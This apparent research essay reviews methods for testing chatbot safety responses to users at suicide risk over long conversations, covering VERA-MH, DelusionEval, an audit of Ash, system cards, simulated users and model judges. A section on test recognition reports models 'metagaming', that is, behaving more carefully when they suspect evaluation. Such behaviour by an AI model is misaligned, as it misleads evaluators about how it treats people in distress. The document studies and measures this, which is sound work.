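Several existing tests could supply parts of this experiment. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, uses a language model to play people at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared an early version's ratings with clinicians' ratings, and *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) described a larger version. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real chat histories to newer models. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support.

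| Test | Source of the user's messages | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | A model playing 100 characters | Up to 30 turns | Five kinds of safe behaviour across a conversation |
| DelusionEval | 18 people who reported harm from chatbots | Up to 20 messages | Delusion-linked and sycophantic behaviour in the next reply |
| Audit of Ash | Users who agreed to share their data | Whole sessions | Whether crisis resources appeared when needed |

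VERA-MH gives one rating for each kind of behaviour over the whole conversation. The top rating for confirming risk, "best practice", requires at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. A chatbot could therefore ask in the third turn, never ask again and still get that rating. Repeating the question without signs of increased risk is rated "suboptimal", which fits the changed response view better than constant care.

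Belli and colleagues point out that a reply that is safe by itself can make a conversation harmful or even unsafe if the chatbot repeats it many times without dealing with the risk. Rating whole conversations can catch this, but it doesn't show when care began to fall. Each conversation also starts afresh, so the test can't measure what carries over to the next one.

DelusionEval comes closer to the design proposed here. Moore and colleagues used 589 conversation histories and gave each model the exact messages up to a chosen point. They returned to the original transcript for each new test, so the model's replies did not change later messages. They also varied how much of a history the model received. With more context, GPT-5.4 showed more delusion-linked behaviour and discouraged violence less often, and the assistant's earlier messages did not fully explain the change.

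Researchers could test distress the same way, by removing earlier distress signals from a real history and checking whether the next reply changes. They would have to account for the fact that the person was responding to a different model. They should also compare the new replies with one another rather than with the original log. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original conversations, it behaved much better than it had the first time. They had chosen the conversations because something went wrong in them, so a second attempt would usually look better even if the model had not improved.

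In the audit of Ash, a model judge checked two batches of 10,000 real user conversations for suicide or self-harm risk and flagged 800. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the rest and found real risk in 80. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80, and the other three involved self-harm but not suicide.

Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that three failures in 20,000 is a lower bound, because nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations the judge did not flag. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The audit also measured only referrals, so a conversation could pass because a banner appeared, even if Ash never asked about safety.

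In two of the three failures, the user had received crisis resources in other sessions. One received them a week before the failure and again three days after it. The audit checked each session separately, so it counted this as a failure, but someone who thinks replies should change with repetition might accept it. The company could use the same records to compare its replies to first and later disclosures. But people who return repeatedly may differ from those who write once, so the records can show how often care falls but not that repetition caused it.

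### What the system cards report

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm. Updates to the system prompt on claude.ai largely fixed the problem. That may be enough for most conversations, but system prompt instructions can lose influence as a conversation grows, so fixes like this are worth testing at 200 turns.

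Anthropic has tested its model on suicide-related conversations without the system prompt, to see the model's own tendencies more clearly. Those tests can't show whether a fix in the system prompt lasts, so the missing experiment should be run both with and without the prompt.

According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, the model did about as well as Mythos 5 in tests with several turns. Anthropic found the same when it compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, although Opus 5's replies were too long and detailed in some conversations about reducing harm. These results cover many kinds of risk, not just self-harm. A model can also match its predecessor if the care of both declines equally during a conversation. (The comparison for Mythos is already a version old, since Mythos 5.2 followed in November, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noted.)

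OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when the broader context, rather than an explicit request, reveals the danger. However, the comparison does not separate repeated distress signals from other context.

Scores from different system cards may not be comparable, as an example from two older versions of GPT-5 shows. In October 2025, OpenAI gave the August version a score of 0.874 for handling self-harm intent and the October version 0.933, where 1 is perfect. It built the tests from difficult cases and warned that they might change. A month later, it published scores for what appear to be the same two versions, and both were 0.893, perhaps because the tests had changed. In the missing experiment, every model should therefore answer the same conversations.

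The reasoning level used in a test also matters. OpenAI runs its mental health tests at the lowest level it offers users, because that covers most use of its models. A test at the highest level could miss a decline in care that most people would encounter.

### Problems with simulated users

Language models can simulate thousands of distressed users without putting anyone at risk, but the simulations are often imperfect. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians rated how realistically the simulated users communicated at an average of 2.89 out of 5. The clinicians said informally that the least realistic feature was the users' tendency to repeat themselves. This is a serious fault in a test of repetition, because the simulator adds repetition that the researchers are trying to control. The developers have since given the simulated users a memory of their earlier statements, which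 seems to help.

The simulated users did not always follow their instructions either. The clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and when they differed, they were nearly always lower. The users' openness about that risk matched the intended level only 37% of the time. Scripted remarks that clinicians have already checked would be more reliable, although a script can't respond if the assistant asks a question.

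Simulated users can also end conversations early. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression or mania. Concerning behaviour increased over the conversations, which lasted up to ten exchanges. But a conversation stopped if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had committed a violation, so the later exchanges came only from conversations that had gone better until then. VERA-MH's simulated users may leave when they expect no more useful information, and many have done so in apparent frustration. Real people leave too, but a test of how conversation length affects care should run every conversation to its planned length.

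### Errors by model judges

The clinicians who tested VERA-MH agreed with one another fairly well (0.77 after correction for chance). The main model judge's ratings matched the clinicians' majority rating slightly better (0.81). However, all the clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the scoring guide. When two of them disagreed, most often one had chosen "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm."

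The four model judges caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians' consensus rated as potentially very harmful. Such errors make a real decline harder to detect. Suppose a judge notices 80% of the cases where the assistant omits a safety question and wrongly reports an omission in 2% of the cases where it asks one. If the rate of asking fell from 95% to 90%, the measured rate would fall from about 94% to 90%, and the experiment would need about 740 conversations per condition instead of 430 to detect the change.

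A judge that becomes less accurate with longer transcripts is a more serious problem, because it could make care appear to decline when it hasn't. To check whether a reply asks about safety, the judge needs only the final message and the reply, so the researchers should leave out the rest. But the judge needs the earlier conversation to decide whether a referral is new, so clinicians should check a sample of the judge's decisions from every condition.

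A second judge gives only partial protection against scoring mistakes. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 between the scores of two model judges from different companies, but both judges could make the same mistakes. In the VERA-MH study, agreement between the main judge and the clinicians ranged from 0.92 for GPT-4o's conversations to 0.71 for Gemini 3's, so a comparison between those chatbots could partly reflect which one was easier to judge.

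### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may reply more carefully than it would to a real person. In September 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Astra's system card with examples of "metagaming", which roughly means a model's reasoning about how it is being evaluated.

Nine carefully worded remarks about despair scattered among questions about spreadsheets may look more artificial than one, so a model might be more likely to recognise the test. It might then become more careful where researchers expect its care to fall, making β₂ look better than it should. If models recognised every test equally often, researchers might overestimate care in all the conditions but could still compare them.

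To check whether the scripts are recognisable as tests, the researchers could mix the test conversations with real ones and ask another model to pick out the tests. If that model finds the tests easier to spot when they include nine earlier remarks, the scripts need more work. The researchers could also compare how often the tested model's written reasoning mentions a test in each condition, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Basing the scripts on real histories, with permission, would make them harder to recognise.

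### What happens to people afterwards

All these tests score what the chatbot writes, and nobody knows how well the scores predict what happens to the person, as Bentley and colleagues acknowledge about VERA-MH. In one of the three failures in the audit of Ash, the chatbot gave no crisis line, but the user later commented that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation. This shows that a missing referral is not the same as a bad outcome, though one comment can't show that the reply was safe or that a crisis line would have made no difference.

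Only a study that follows people over time could connect the two. It would be wrong to assign someone in distress to weaker care, but a company could ask for users' consent and randomly assign them to one of two good responses. For example, one version could repeat the crisis line after a user declines it, while the other first asks what put the user off. Both would keep asking about safety.

Suicide attempts are too rare to serve as the main outcome in most trials. If 1% of participants attempted suicide during the study, detecting a reduction to 0.8% would take about 35,000 people in each group. Researchers could instead ask whether people contacted a friend or a service within a week, which would need far fewer participants. But people who contact someone aren't necessarily safer, so even a clear result would leave the effect on suicide uncertain.
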